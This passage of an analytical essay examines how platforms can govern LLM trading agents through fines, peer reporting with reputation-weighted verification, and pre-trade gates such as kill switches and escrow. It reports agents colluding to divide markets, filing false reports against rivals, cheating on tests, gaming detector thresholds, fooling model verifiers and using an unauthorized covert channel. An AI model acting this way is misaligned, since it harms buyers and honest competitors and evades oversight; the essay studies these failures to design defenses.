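The threat of penalties did not stop the firms from dividing the market. Across the 90 governed runs, the controller issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and it took at least one enforcement action in 81 of them. On average, the first sanction took effect in about the fifth round. The firms did not reach tier 0 in any run under any regime.

The fines were large enough in principle. A 35 percent fine on a profit of $1,800 in a round is $630, which would deter a firm from dividing the market if the firm were fined for at least 56 percent of the rounds in which it did so. A 100 percent fine would deter it if imposed for only 20 percent of those rounds. But escalation gives the firms time to profit before they face the heavier fines. If they divide the market for five rounds without a fine, then continue for three more and pay 35, 75 and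 100 percent, their total gains exceed their total fines until the third fine.

Fines could also be far apart. By round 25, one GPT-5 Mini firm had paid $3,028.20, which matches one fine at each of the three rates on a profit of $1,442. The notice it received that round still threatened to take all of its profit and credited it with no clean rounds, but the controller had not fined it since round 11. Over the 25 rounds, its fines averaged about $121 a round, a third of what a firm can gain by dividing the market.

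The controller rejected another 244 requests for suspension because the firms had not colluded for long enough without a break. The rejections helped buyers, because suspending one of two firms creates a monopoly. With the experiment's costs and capacity limit, a monopolist would maximize its profit by charging $72.50 for one good and $77.50 for the other, more than the $70 that buyers pay when both firms collude. On a marketplace with hundreds of sellers, suspending one would barely affect prices.

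### Fines or notices?

The governed firms received individual feedback every round as well as fines, and the researchers did not test the two separately. The feedback included instructions for firms under review to diversify across goods and avoid dividing the market. An agent might follow these instructions regardless of the fines. The written prohibition also named market division, but its text did not change in response to a firm's conduct.

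*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) provides some evidence that deducting profits can reduce collusion even when agents aren't told about the penalty. Garra had pairs of DeepSeek-V3.1 agents set prices in repeated rounds. In one version of the market, a penalty was deducted from a firm's profits and grew as the firm kept its prices high, but the agents were not told about it. On a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price, prices under the more collusive of two prompts averaged 0.57 without penalties, 0.24 with a written warning and 0.08 with the deductions. Garra searched the agents' plans and found no clear sign that they had recognized a regulator, so they may simply have learned that high prices earned less. The size of the effect is uncertain because Garra used one model and only seven runs per condition.

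Small or unpredictable fines may do much less. In another price-setting market, *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports that fines set by a language model acting as a "Warden" had only a minor effect. The firms' extra profit fell from 44 to 39 percent of what full collusion would bring, a difference well within the margin of error. The Warden's fines were generally a few percent of profits, far below the 35 to 100 percent in the governance graph, which may explain much of the difference in results. The paper notes that profits stayed above the competitive level both in its own study and in that of Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues.

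The graph also had an advantage over the written prohibition because the researchers tuned its penalties but tested only one fixed text of the prohibition. They tried several sets of penalties, discarded those that failed to reduce severe market division, and checked the best ones on a second family of models. They then fixed the settings and collected new runs for the final comparison, so the result does not merely reflect a lucky selection.

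### Dividing a market without harming buyers

The detector and the collusion score both rely on concentration and specialization. A firm that learns to keep these statistics low avoids fines and improves its score, whether or not buyers benefit. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues report no measure of consumer welfare.

In this market, the score can differ sharply from the harm to buyers. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues note that Lin and colleagues' agents often settled on about 80 units of one good and 5 of the other. If both firms do this with their cheaper goods, the run counts as severe collusion, although prices are lower than under competition. But if each firm makes 30 units of each good, the score shows no collusion, although buyers pay the same $70 as they would if the firms divided the market completely.

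| Units each firm makes (cheaper good / other good) | Price of each good | Profit per firm per round | Collusion tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47 / 27 (competitive benchmark) | $63.33 | $1,444 | 0 |
| 60 / 0 | $70.00 | $1,800 | 4 |
| 80 / 5 | $57.50 | $1,438 | 4 |
| 30 / 30 | $70.00 | $1,500 | 0 |

The detector has a signal for firms whose quantities stay too similar, so it might catch the last case even though the score does not. It may also punish firms that gain nothing from dividing the market. The GPT-5 Mini firm that lost its entire round profit of $1,442 was earning almost exactly the competitive amount.

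Lin and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring market division and consumer harm separately. Many of their models divided the market, but only a few restricted output enough to hurt buyers. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) instead tests whether firms punish each other for competing, since that enforcement is what makes an outcome collusive.

The lower profits under the graph are weak evidence that buyers gained. Total profit fell by about $13,000 per run, or 16 percent. There were an average of 4.7 fines per run, each equal to 35 to 100 percent of a competitive round's profit. If the reported profits are net of fines, these would explain between about a fifth and a half of the drop. The rest could come from lower prices or from firms making the good they are worse at producing, which costs them an extra $10 a unit.

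### Agents that learn the thresholds

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that a two-firm market leaves out contracts, private information and new competitors. They also warn that agents may learn to satisfy fixed thresholds without changing their underlying behavior. They want further tests with three or more firms, communication between firms, and attempts to find loopholes such as cycles of violations that cost nothing.

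A firm could alternate between breaking the rules and complying, because warnings carry no fine and expire if the firm behaves. In one published notice, a firm in round 5 is under review until round 11. If a firm could divide the market for five rounds, receive a warning and then comply for six rounds, it would gain an average of $162 a round without paying a fine. The platform could prevent this by making each new warning last longer or by counting violations over a longer period.

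The recovery threshold is also generous. Concentration must fall to 0.65 or below, which allows one firm to keep 77 percent of a good's sales, compared with 64 percent under competition. The published notices named the categories the detector monitored but not the thresholds, so the experiment provides little evidence about agents that read the full file and aim just below the limits. A platform could keep the thresholds secret, but then a firm could not check whether its fine was correct.

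The firms also had no separate channel for communicating and could signal only through the quantities they produced. With a channel, they could agree on how to share the market while keeping every statistic within bounds. A platform cannot assume that no channel exists. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) describes an incident in July 2026 in which about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation in OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations found an unauthorized channel and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

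### Does one graph suit every model?

If agents are interchangeable black boxes, a platform can design one graph for all of them. In the Cournot experiment, the graph helped every model, but it lowered the mean tier by 1.67 for pairs of Grok-4 Fast agents and only 0.86 for pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents.

In *Institutional Red-Teaming*, Chen (2026) found larger differences in a game where three agents contribute to a common target and a rule decides who is eliminated if they fall short. Changing only that rule changed the average share of agents eliminated by 22 to 58 percentage points, depending on the model. But no rule was safest for all seven models. Six were safest under a rule that eliminated nobody until the final round and then everyone if the group had failed, while Gemini 3 Pro was safest under one that eliminated the richest agent after each failed round.

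The wording of a published rule also affects how agents behave. In one version of the game, GPT-5.1 agents eliminated the poorest agent in 22 percent of games when the rule did not identify who would bear the loss, and in 81 percent when it did, although the payoffs were identical. A platform that publishes its penalties should therefore test both the wording and the amounts, and test them again when many of its users change models.

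Pierucci and colleagues accept that their approach shifts the alignment problem from designing agents to designing institutions. A graph with five standings has up to 25 moves, each with its own trigger, penalty and duration. Managing the graph is still easier than inspecting every agent, since the platform controls it and can change it without retraining anyone's model. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also suggest using the record of cases and penalties as a training signal for agents. That could make compliance more reliable, but training against a fixed detector could teach agents where its thresholds are.

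Mistaken penalties also need a remedy. Törnberg argues that anyone who exercises authority over agents should record and justify their decisions, and that independent appeals should be able to overturn them. The governance graph provides the record, so a deployer can see which rule its agent broke and on what evidence. But the graph in the experiment has no status for a firm that is appealing, so a firm the detector wrongly accused must still pay the fine and change its production to recover.

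## The case for letting agents report one another

The governance graph's detector needs only market statistics, but someone has to read a product description to tell whether it is misleading. A platform with millions of listings can read only a few of them closely. Sellers already read one another's listings to assess the competition. If they report the violations they find, the platform can save its own checks for listings that have drawn a complaint.

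Reports raise the chance of detection, so a smaller sanction can deter. If the platform detects 5 percent of false claims on its own, it needs a $2,000 sanction to deter a claim worth $100. If ten competitors see each listing and each independently reports a false claim 10 percent of the time, at least one reports it 65 percent of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If the verifier upholds three-quarters of those complaints, the chance of detection is about 49 percent even without the platform's own checks, and a sanction of about $205 is enough.

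### Will agents report?

The 10 percent in this example could be far too low or too high, depending on the model. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026) gave teams of agents coding tasks that nobody could complete honestly, because one of the tests contradicted the instructions. In 140 teams, a scripted teammate announced in the team chat that it had cheated by writing the expected answer into its code. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 agents reported the cheating to the user, without being asked, in 87 to 97 percent of their final reports. Agents on the other five models did so in 0 to 20 percent. Telling agents that a human auditor read the chat made little difference.

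Part of the gap arose because GPT-5.6 Sol agents finished their work without ever opening the message. The two Claude models were also the only ones that never cheated. A platform may therefore receive most of its reports from agents running on a few models, and few reports where those models are rare.

Some evidence suggests that agents enforce norms unprompted outside the laboratory. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) found that on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, posts with potentially risky instructions drew more norm-enforcing replies than other posts did. But a disapproving reply imposes no penalty on the offender.

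Agents seem much less willing to pay to punish one another. In a public goods game, players decide how much to pay into a pot that benefits everyone, and people contribute more if they can pay to fine one another. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), the option to fine did not raise contributions among language-model agents of any size tested. Two of the models in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) never paid to punish. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), agents drafted their own rules in 30 runs. They often proposed penalties for an overseer to administer, but never a rule under which one agent would pay to punish another.

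Reporting is easier for an agent, because filing a report takes almost no effort and the platform applies the penalty. The agent still needs a reason to report. A seller that loses customers to a false claim has one, but two firms that divide a market both gain from it, so neither will report the other. To catch collusion, the platform would need reports from buyers' agents or a detector like the one in the governance graph.

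### Three simulated platforms

The most detailed test of peer reporting is the July 2026 study by Ye and Steinhardt, who argue that monitoring every agent individually is hard to scale on a decentralized platform. They built three environments:

- In the marketing environment, 16 to 64 agents each promoted a product. Each of 64 simulated users voted for one post per round, and an agent's reward was its number of votes.
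- In the chatbot environment, the platform paired the agents, gave both members of a pair the same user request, and let five simulated users choose the better answer. The winner earned a point.
- In the fishery, 4 to 20 agents shared a lake that could hold 3,000 fish. Each agent could catch up to 100 fish a round, and the fishery closed for good if fewer than 100 fish were left.

Each simulation lasted 15 rounds, and the researchers ran every setting with eight random seeds. The instructions listed the rules, described reporting as every agent's responsibility, and warned that a report could get its target banned. An agent removed from the platform earned nothing for the remaining rounds. In early trials of the chatbot environment, agents seldom thought of reporting, so the researchers added a note there reminding all agents to consider it.

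Half the agents in each simulation were compliant and half were not. The researchers produced the noncompliant agents in four ways. One was the training on bad advice and insecure code described earlier, and the other three were prompts. The first prompt told agents to win at all costs, the second added a hint that the enforcement system could eliminate competitors, and the third explicitly told them to file reports for that purpose. Testing each of the four kinds of agent in three environments gave twelve settings.

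### False reports against competitors

The researchers first tested the simplest mechanism, which removed any agent that another agent reported. In the marketing and chatbot environments, the agents trained on bad data filed far more false reports than the compliant agents, although neither their training nor their instructions had suggested this. One agent planned to report a rival because "their product seems to be a direct competitor to mine." A few threatened competitors or asked other agents to report a third party. The pattern also appeared in a second model, GPT-OSS-120B. In the marketing environment, it grew stronger when the researchers increased the bad training data from 10,000 to 20,000 examples.

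As a result, the platform removed compliant agents nearly as fast as violators. No sanction, however large, can deter violations if the platform is as likely to punish a compliant agent as a violator.

In the fishery, the same kind of agent filed mostly accurate reports. Ye and Steinhardt attribute this to the agents' incentives. A marketing agent benefits when any competitor is removed, honest or not, while a fishing agent loses most from competitors that overfish. The lake replaces at most 225 fish a round under the researchers' regrowth formula, or about 11 for each of the 20 agents. A few agents that take 100 each can therefore ruin everyone, including other rule-breakers, so any agent benefits from reporting them.

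That incentive did not restrain the agents prompted to win at all costs. They reported indiscriminately in the fishery too, and most of the agents were gone within three rounds. The contrast suggests that false reporting is least likely where violations directly hurt the potential reporters and their instructions leave them free to notice the harm.

People also use reports against competitors. Van der Sar's *Copyright-Strike-for-Hire* describes a Florida lawsuit between two sellers of $120 photo books about dogs. The complaint alleges that one seller asked its followers to report the other for fraud, and that Instagram then suspended the other seller's account. A contractor then allegedly filed six copyright notices against the suspended seller's posts, using that seller's own name. No court has yet tested these claims. If they are true, a platform that tracks how reliable reporters are must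 first verify their identities.

### Five ways to handle a report

Under the mechanism that Ye and Steinhardt call Naive, every reported agent is removed, so any agent can eliminate any other by reporting it. Their next four mechanisms limit this power.

Under **Checked**, a small language model reviews every report, using the target's last three rounds of actions and the reporter's stated reason. The platform removes the target only if the model finds a clear violation. This design is weak because reporters face no penalty for rejected reports. If the model wrongly upheld one false report in ten, and its errors were independent, an agent that falsely reported the same rival in all 15 rounds would have a 79 percent chance of getting the rival removed.

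**Backfire** removes the reporter if the verifier rejects the report. This makes false reports risky, but it also removes agents that make honest mistakes or whose accurate reports are wrongly rejected. If the verifier rejected a quarter of accurate reports, an honest agent that filed five of them would have only a 24 percent chance of staying on the platform. It would do better not to report, and the platform would lose accurate reports as a result.

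**RepVote** weights each report by the reporter's record. If the verifier has upheld v of an agent's reports and rejected f, its reputation is

R = (α + v) / (α + β + v + f).

The constants α and β set a newcomer's starting reputation. Ye and Steinhardt use 2 and 1, as if every agent arrived with two upheld reports and one rejected report, so R starts at 2/3. Each report adds the reporter's reputation to the target's suspicion score. The verifier examines the target only when this score reaches 2/3, and the score then returns to zero. One report from a newcomer is therefore enough to trigger a check, but it takes several from agents with poor records. This protects accused agents and spares the platform many pointless checks.

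An agent can still mix accurate and false reports. If fewer than a third of its reports are false, its reputation stays above 2/3 in the long run, and each false report triggers a check. Counting every rejected report k times, so that kf replaces f, makes this harder. With k = 3, an agent must keep its false reports below one in seven to stay above 2/3. But an agent that accepts a lower reputation can file more false reports than that, and if half are false, R levels off at 0.25.

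**EscRepVote** removes this stable level by making each rejected report count more than the one before. The first counts k times, the second 2k, the third 3k, and so on, which gives

R = (α + v) / (α + β + v + kf(f + 1)/2).

An agent with 10 upheld and 10 rejected reports has a reputation of 12/23 if rejected reports count once, 12/43 if they count three times, and 12/178 if that weight also grows with each rejection. The last column below shows how many of 300 reports could be false before an agent's reputation fell below its starting value, assuming the verifier catches every false report.

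| How rejected reports count | Reputation after 10 upheld and 10 rejected | Reports at that reputation needed for a check | False reports possible out of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once (RepVote) | 0.52 | 2 | 100 |
| Three times | 0.28 | 3 | 42 |
| Three times, escalating (EscRepVote) | 0.07 | 10 | 9 |

To reach these maximums, an agent could file all its accurate reports first and then spend the reputation it had built up.

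EscRepVote responds to false reporting by ignoring the agent's reports, never by removing the agent. European law treats people who abuse reporting systems in much the same way. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), as quoted in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, requires online platforms to warn anyone who frequently submits manifestly unfounded notices, and then to stop processing their notices for a reasonable period.

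### How the mechanisms compared

Ye and Steinhardt scored each mechanism by how well it separated violators from compliant agents. They plotted the share of violators removed against the share of compliant agents removed, round by round. They then divided the area under this curve by the area that random removal would produce over the same range. Random removal scores 1, and a mechanism that always removed violators at twice the rate of compliant agents would score 2.

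| Environment and source of bad behavior | Naive | Checked | Backfire | RepVote | EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing, bad training data | 1.33 | 1.89 | 1.95 | 2.30 | 2.76 |
| Marketing, told to win | 1.97 | 3.38 | 1.73 | 3.26 | 3.25 |
| Marketing, hint to abuse reports | 1.14 | 1.89 | 2.13 | 2.22 | 2.43 |
| Marketing, told to abuse reports | 0.91 | 1.34 | 3.00 | 1.63 | 1.94 |
| Chatbots, bad training data | 1.10 | 1.89 | 0.72 | 1.41 | 2.39 |
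| Chatbots, told to win | 2.18 | 5.07 | 3.87 | 3.35 | 3.93 |
| Chatbots, hint to abuse reports | 1.05 | 2.15 | 5.80 | 3.16 | 4.16 |
| Chatbots, told to abuse reports | 0.74 | 1.36 | 6.83 | 1.62 | 1.83 |
| Fishery, bad training data | 3.14 | 3.76 | 4.23 | 7.65 | 4.47 |
| Fishery, told to win | 0.81 | 1.24 | 1.62 | 1.25 | 1.91 |
| Fishery, hint to abuse reports | 0.97 | 1.15 | 2.00 | 1.52 | 1.77 |
| Fishery, told to abuse reports | 0.92 | 0.92 | 2.45 | 1.56 | 2.23 |

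EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 settings and never scored below 1.77. Backfire was the best mechanism in five of the six settings where prompts encouraged abuse, because agents that lie constantly soon file a report that the verifier rejects. But it also had the worst result in the table, scoring 0.72 among chatbots with bad training data, where it removed compliant agents faster than violators. EscRepVote is therefore safer for a platform that doesn't know what to expect, though a platform that knows it faces many malicious reports might choose Backfire.

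Small differences in the table mean little. In the marketing environment with bad training data, EscRepVote scored 2.76 over eight seeds in the main experiment. In a separate test of different values of k, it scored 3.40 over four seeds with the standard value of 3. Its advantage over Naive and its lack of very bad results are more reliable than its exact rank in any row.

The scores also measure removal rather than deterrence. Agents saw a list of those the platform had banned but were not told directly whether it had upheld their own reports, so they had little chance to learn that false reports would damage their reputation. EscRepVote works by making false reports useless. The experiment does not show whether agents would file fewer of them if they knew this, or whether they would break the other rules less often for fear of being reported.

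### The verifier's errors and costs

All the mechanisms except Naive depend on the verifier. Ye and Steinhardt used Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, because a large model would cost too much to run on every report. Most models that small are poor judges. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) found that GPT-4o, models with at least 32 billion parameters, and a few smaller models were adequate for basic quality and security assessments. Even so, the small verifier was much better than none, beating Naive in eleven settings and tying with it in the twelfth.

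A larger model would not necessarily fix the problem. In *PROBE*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) studied a flight-booking agent that had to follow 20 policies. They first used a language model to judge whether the agent had complied with four of them, including one that requires the customer's explicit confirmation before the agent changes a booking. Two annotators labeled 208 cases and agreed almost perfectly, but the model matched them on only 39.6 percent. It mostly reported violations that had not occurred, and it was wrong every time it reported a violation of the confirmation policy.

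A verifier's errors become more serious when agents can learn from them. Mishra and colleagues trained another model to provoke violations and rewarded it according to the verifier's verdicts. In one training run, supposed confirmation violations rose from 133 to 302, but a check written in code confirmed none of them. Ye and Steinhardt suggest that platforms might pay small bonuses for accurate reports to encourage agents to file them. If a model decides which reports are accurate, the bonuses could also teach agents to write inaccurate reports that the model accepts.

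A false reporter can easily influence the decision because the verifier reads the reason it gives. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifiers that grade AI models' answers during training, cites cases in which simple patterns of text fooled model-based verifiers up to 78 percent of the time. Ye and Steinhardt acknowledge that they did not test attacks on the verifier. One precaution would be to show the verifier the target's actions without the reporter's argument, but it might then miss a subtle violation that an honest reporter had explained.

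The platform could also ask several models for a verdict. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), the mistakes made by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by only 16 to 21 percent on average. On coding tasks, GPT-5.4 tended to invent requirements, while the other two sometimes overlooked missing steps. A second model should therefore catch some errors, but the benefit of adding more shrinks quickly. *Checking the Checkers* reports that nine leading models together were worth only about two independent votes.

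Every extra opinion also costs money. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) points out that a check in code takes microseconds, while a model takes seconds and is billed for the text it processes. If a rule says that a seller must ship within three days, a program can compare two dates. The paper also found that language models cannot be trusted to decide which rules code can settle. Some waste money by sending simple comparisons to a model, and others rely on code where it misses violations. A platform's designers should choose between code and a model themselves, and use a model only where a rule calls for judgment.

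Reputation can also save the verifier time, because the platform can ignore reports from agents with poor records. EscRepVote used up to 37 percent less of the verifier's time than Checked in 8 of the 12 settings. It used more in the other four, including 71 percent more in the marketing environment when the prompt told agents to abuse reports.

### Honest mistakes and mixed populations

Honest agents also make mistakes, and under EscRepVote these build up. Suppose the verifier rejects 5 percent of an honest agent's reports, either because the agent was wrong or because the verifier was. After 120 reports, the agent's reputation is slightly below a newcomer's. After 1,000 reports, it is 0.20, and the platform largely disregards one of its most active reporters. In the long run, escalation reduces the reputation of any agent with a constant error rate to zero. This hardly matters in 15 rounds,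 but a permanent platform would have to let old rejections expire or judge agents by their recent error rate.

The simulations' division of agents into good and bad, with about half of them bad, also makes enforcement look easier than it would be on most marketplaces. Suppose that a verifier upholds 80 percent of reports against violators and 10 percent of reports against honest agents. If half the reported agents are violators, 89 percent of the agents the platform removes will be violators. If only one reported agent in twenty is a violator, that figure falls to 30 percent. A verifier that is good enough for a platform full of scammers could therefore be unacceptable on one where most reports are mistakes or attacks on competitors.

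Many real sellers would fall between the two groups, mostly following the rules and sometimes exaggerating. Ye and Steinhardt counted an agent as a violator if their evaluation model found even one clear violation in the simulation, and every sanction was permanent removal. No new agents joined, and a removed agent could not return under another name, though it might on an open marketplace. For ambiguous cases, Ye and Steinhardt suggest milder penalties, such as a temporary suspension or a limit on how many people see an agent's posts. Honest sellers would then lose less from a mistaken report, and competitors would gain less from a false one. But real violators would also lose less, so the platform would have to detect violations more often to deter them.

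## The case for mandatory procedures

Fines and reports from other agents come after a violation. By the time a competitor reports the battery seller and the platform acts, some buyers already own untested batteries. A platform can instead require a check before a listing appears or an order takes effect. Supporters of mandatory procedures argue that when a program can check a rule in advance, blocking a violation is more reliable than fining the agent afterward, especially if the agent ignores penalties or nobody can find its owner.

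Few checks are perfect, though, and a rejected agent can try again. Suppose a program recognizes 95 percent of forged test certificates. An agent that submits 20 different forgeries has a 64 percent chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.95²⁰), if the program's errors are independent. The platform can limit the number of attempts or charge for rejected ones. If the check blocks a share b of forgeries, a successful forgery earns g, and each rejected one costs the deployer F, forging stops paying once

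bF ≥ (1 − b)g.

With b at 95 percent and g at $100, F needs to be only about $5.26, so a very small sanction is enough when the check is good. An honest seller who mistypes a certificate number would also lose only that amount.

### One order and six gates

Suppose a retailer's purchasing agent orders $20,000 of batteries. The platform could make the order pass through these steps:

1. Registration. The agent presents a credential that names its deployer, perhaps from an identity registry of the kind the proposed Ethereum standard ERC-8004 describes. Without one, it cannot place an order.
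2. Limits on size and rate. A program compares the order with the agent's ceiling, say $25,000, and counts the orders it has placed in the past hour.
3. Compliance check. The platform sends the certificate number in the listing to the testing laboratory. If the laboratory has no such certificate, the order stops.
4. Escrow. The platform takes $20,000 from the retailer and holds it, so that neither side can spend it.
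5. Evaluation and release. An evaluator tests a sample of the delivery. If the batteries pass, the platform pays the seller, and if they fail, it refunds the retailer.
6. Kill switch. At any point, the platform or the deployer can cancel the agent's unfinished orders and cut off its access.

Only some of these steps prevent a violation outright. The seller can still ship bad batteries under escrow, but it gains nothing if the evaluator notices. The size limit caps the loss from a malfunctioning agent, whatever the cause. The kill switch stops further orders but cannot reverse settled ones.

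### Rules for trading algorithms

Stock markets have required gates like these for years, because a faulty trading program can do great damage before anyone notices. The U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission adopted its market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, in 2010. Under the rule, a broker that gives clients access to an exchange must have checks that reject orders above preset credit or capital thresholds, and orders whose price, size or repetition suggests an error. It must also block trades in securities that the client may not buy or sell. With narrow exceptions, the broker must have direct and exclusive control over these checks, so clients cannot loosen them.

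The European Union's MiFID II directive, in force since 2018, puts duties on both trading firms and exchanges. Under the accompanying regulation, a firm that trades by algorithm must limit the price, value and volume of each order and the number of messages it sends. After a set number of repeated executions, its system must switch itself off until a designated employee turns it back on. The firm also needs a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel all its unexecuted orders. Exchanges must be able to reject orders outside their own price and volume thresholds and halt trading when prices move sharply, and they must require members to test their algorithms.

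A legal duty to install a control does not guarantee that the control works. In August 2012, when the American rule requiring brokers to have such controls was already in force, faulty software at the broker Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. Knight had set a limit on the account where the unwanted positions accumulated, but had not connected it to any system that could stop an order. The Securities and Exchange Commission later fined the firm $12 million. Mandatory procedures therefore also rely on sanctions against whoever should have installed the control, and a regulated broker is much easier to find and fine than an anonymous agent.

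These rules also show that advance checks suit some violations better than others. A program can instantly compare an order's price and size with a limit. Spoofing, in which a trader places orders intending to cancel them, is much harder for a program to recognize because each order looks legitimate when it arrives.

### Limits outside the model

Published designs for trading agents mostly lack these controls. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) reviews 15 academic designs for trading agents based on language models. None of the papers describes a way to halt trading without waiting for the model to respond. None of the seven designs with public code enforces a stop-loss (an automatic exit once a loss reaches a set size) or a position limit outside the model. That code cannot execute real orders, so commercial products may be better protected. But the paper also cites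 a survey in which 72 percent of US banks lacked kill switches for their AI models or procedures for reporting failures.

To measure the effect of the missing controls, researchers tested how three models traded a single position. All three sold everything after one fake headline, and did so again after reading the fake press release that cost Emulex $2.2 billion of its market value in 16 minutes in 2000. The researchers then simulated a market in which hundreds of agents made the same decisions. With 400 agents, one fake headline crashed the market in every run. In a simulated crash modeled on the one in 2010, with no fake headline, 400 agents that sold when prices fell deepened the drop from 9.2 percent to 17.3 percent.

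The trading pause that US exchanges apply to large stocks did not start in any of 300 runs with the fake headline. A mechanism that froze orders without input from the model, together with hard loss limits outside the model, removed both effects. This strongly supports placing gates close to the agent, although the simulation made the problem severe by having each agent sell its whole position in one order and all the orders arrive within one decision cycle. The agents that sold had not broken any rule, so no fine could have deterred them. A limit on their orders worked without anyone having to prove misconduct.

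Agents trading on live market data also provide some evidence. In *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions*, Naja, Odtallah and colleagues (2026) analyzed 2,627 closed cryptocurrency positions from four of their own company's agents over about six months. The model chooses what to trade, in which direction, and at what loss to exit, while a separate program places the orders and closes the positions. Measured by value, 97.5 percent of losses stayed within the agents' declared limits, and the agents kept to a maximum of five open positions in 23 of 24 runs. The agent that lost money followed its rules about as well as the others, so the controls did not depend on profitable trading.

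The results come from a firm that sells such agents, and only 18 percent of the positions involved real orders. The model also set its own loss limit for each trade, so the 97.5 percent figure shows that the program closed positions roughly at those limits, but not that the limits were sensible. More seriously, a configuration setting turned off the automatic exits between August 13 and 25. The American rule guards against this by giving control to the broker instead of the trader. A platform that relies on each deployer to run its own limits should at least verify that they are switched on.

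### Escrow and the honesty of evaluators

Other proposals put a program between two agents that want to make a deal. Cognizant's *A Deterministic Arbiter for Transactions in an Agentic Marketplace* (2026) describes a demonstration in which language models may search and discuss but cannot set a binding price.

The buyer's agent gives the arbiter, an ordinary program, a private spending ceiling. The seller's software submits a sealed bid with the lowest price it will accept. If the ceiling is at least as high as the seller's minimum, the program sets the price halfway between that minimum and the lower of the buyer's ceiling and the catalogue price. The customer must approve the offer before the system holds any money.

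For a trip with a catalogue price of $1,050, a seller's minimum of $910 and a buyer's ceiling of $1,000, the price is $955. The buyer's agent cannot overspend, however persuasive the seller's agent is. But the rule rewards false bids. A seller that states a minimum of $990 instead of $910 receives $995, and the program cannot detect the false minimum. The seller's only risk is stating a minimum above the buyer's ceiling and losing the sale.

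Even when a program can settle the price, someone has to judge whether the work is good. ERC-8183, a proposed Ethereum standard, gives this job to an evaluator. The buyer locks the payment in a smart contract, the provider submits the work, and the evaluator decides whether the contract pays the provider or refunds the buyer. The cryptocurrency exchange OKX launched an agent marketplace in 2026 that combines escrow with evaluators who can lose their own stakes.

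The stake matters because both sides have a reason to bribe the evaluator. On a $20,000 job, a provider that delivers nothing useful would pay almost $20,000 for a favorable verdict. A dishonest buyer might pay for an unfavorable one if it could then get a refund and keep a copy of the work. If the platform detects half of all corrupt verdicts and takes the evaluator's whole stake each time, the stake must be at least $40,000 to make a $20,000 bribe unprofitable. With three evaluators deciding by majority, the provider must bribe two and can offer each at most $10,000. A stake of $20,000 each is then enough, but together they lock up $60,000, and the buyer must pay for three opinions.

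Honest evaluators also make mistakes. If they wrongly reject 5 percent of good work, a provider must raise its prices by about 5.3 percent to earn the same amount. A right of appeal would reduce this cost but delay payment.

How a platform pays for information also affects its verdicts. In *The Market Is the Reward*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) simulated a market for contracts on future events and compared two ways of paying a monitor that supplied evidence for settling the contracts. When the monitor was paid for each report, it flooded the record with repeats, and 2.22 contracts per simulated world were settled wrongly, compared with 0.80 when it was paid only for new evidence. They recommend stating in advance what counts as fulfilling a contract, allowing time to challenge an outcome before it becomes final, and keeping the people or agents who judge outcomes separate from those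 who trade on them.

### Spending limits that depend on test results

*The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* proposes that platforms set each agent's limits according to how reliably it behaves under pressure instead of how capable it is. In three tests, auditors would check whether the agent still follows its constraints when its instructions are compressed, whether it accepts fabricated claims, and how it responds to ethical conflicts and invented institutional pressure. The agent's worst result would determine its tier, and the tier would determine which actions it may take and how much money it may risk.

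Suppose the second tier requires 0.5 on every test and allows $1,000 of exposure, while the third requires 0.7 and allows $10,000. An agent that scores 0.90, 0.85 and 0.55 stays in the second tier, since its lowest score is below 0.7. The proposal uses the lowest score because the tests are nearly uncorrelated, so a good result on one gives little assurance about another.

Certification also wears off. After t days, the agent's effective score is

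certified score × e^(−λt),

where λ sets the rate of decline. At 1 percent a day, the score of 0.55 falls below 0.5 after about ten days, and the agent drops a tier unless it passes a new audit. Random spot checks can demote it sooner. Registration also records a cryptographic digest of the model's weights, and any change to them cancels the certificate. An agent may delegate a task only to another agent that is certified for it, and bears the penalty if that agent fails.

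The paper proves that no agent's exposure can exceed its tier's ceiling. This follows almost directly from the definitions, since exposure means the total penalties in the agent's current contracts and the platform refuses contracts that would push that total over the ceiling. The ceiling does not limit harm to outsiders. A battery seller with $1,000 of contractual penalties could still cause a $100,000 fire. The paper's proof that groups of colluding agents cannot gain a higher tier has a similar gap, because it covers only chains of delegation, and two sellers can quietly divide a market without delegating anything to each other.

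The tests may also not measure the right thing. In the test of ethical conflict, an agent scores zero unless it changes its position or becomes clearly less confident, but a deployer may want an agent that handles money to hold firm against invented pressure. Four of the seven models tested passed the threshold of 0.5, and the two with the best reasoning, o3 and GPT-5, did not. Before using the scores to decide who may do business, a platform would need to find out whether agents with high scores actually break fewer rules when they trade.

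### Checking legal authority

Even an agent within its spending limit may lack the authority to make a particular deal. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, point out that current technical protocols can establish that an agent exists and has permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly authorized its actions. They propose registering each agent as a legal object tied to an identified person or organization. A machine-readable legal document, cryptographically attached to the agent, would state what the agent may do.

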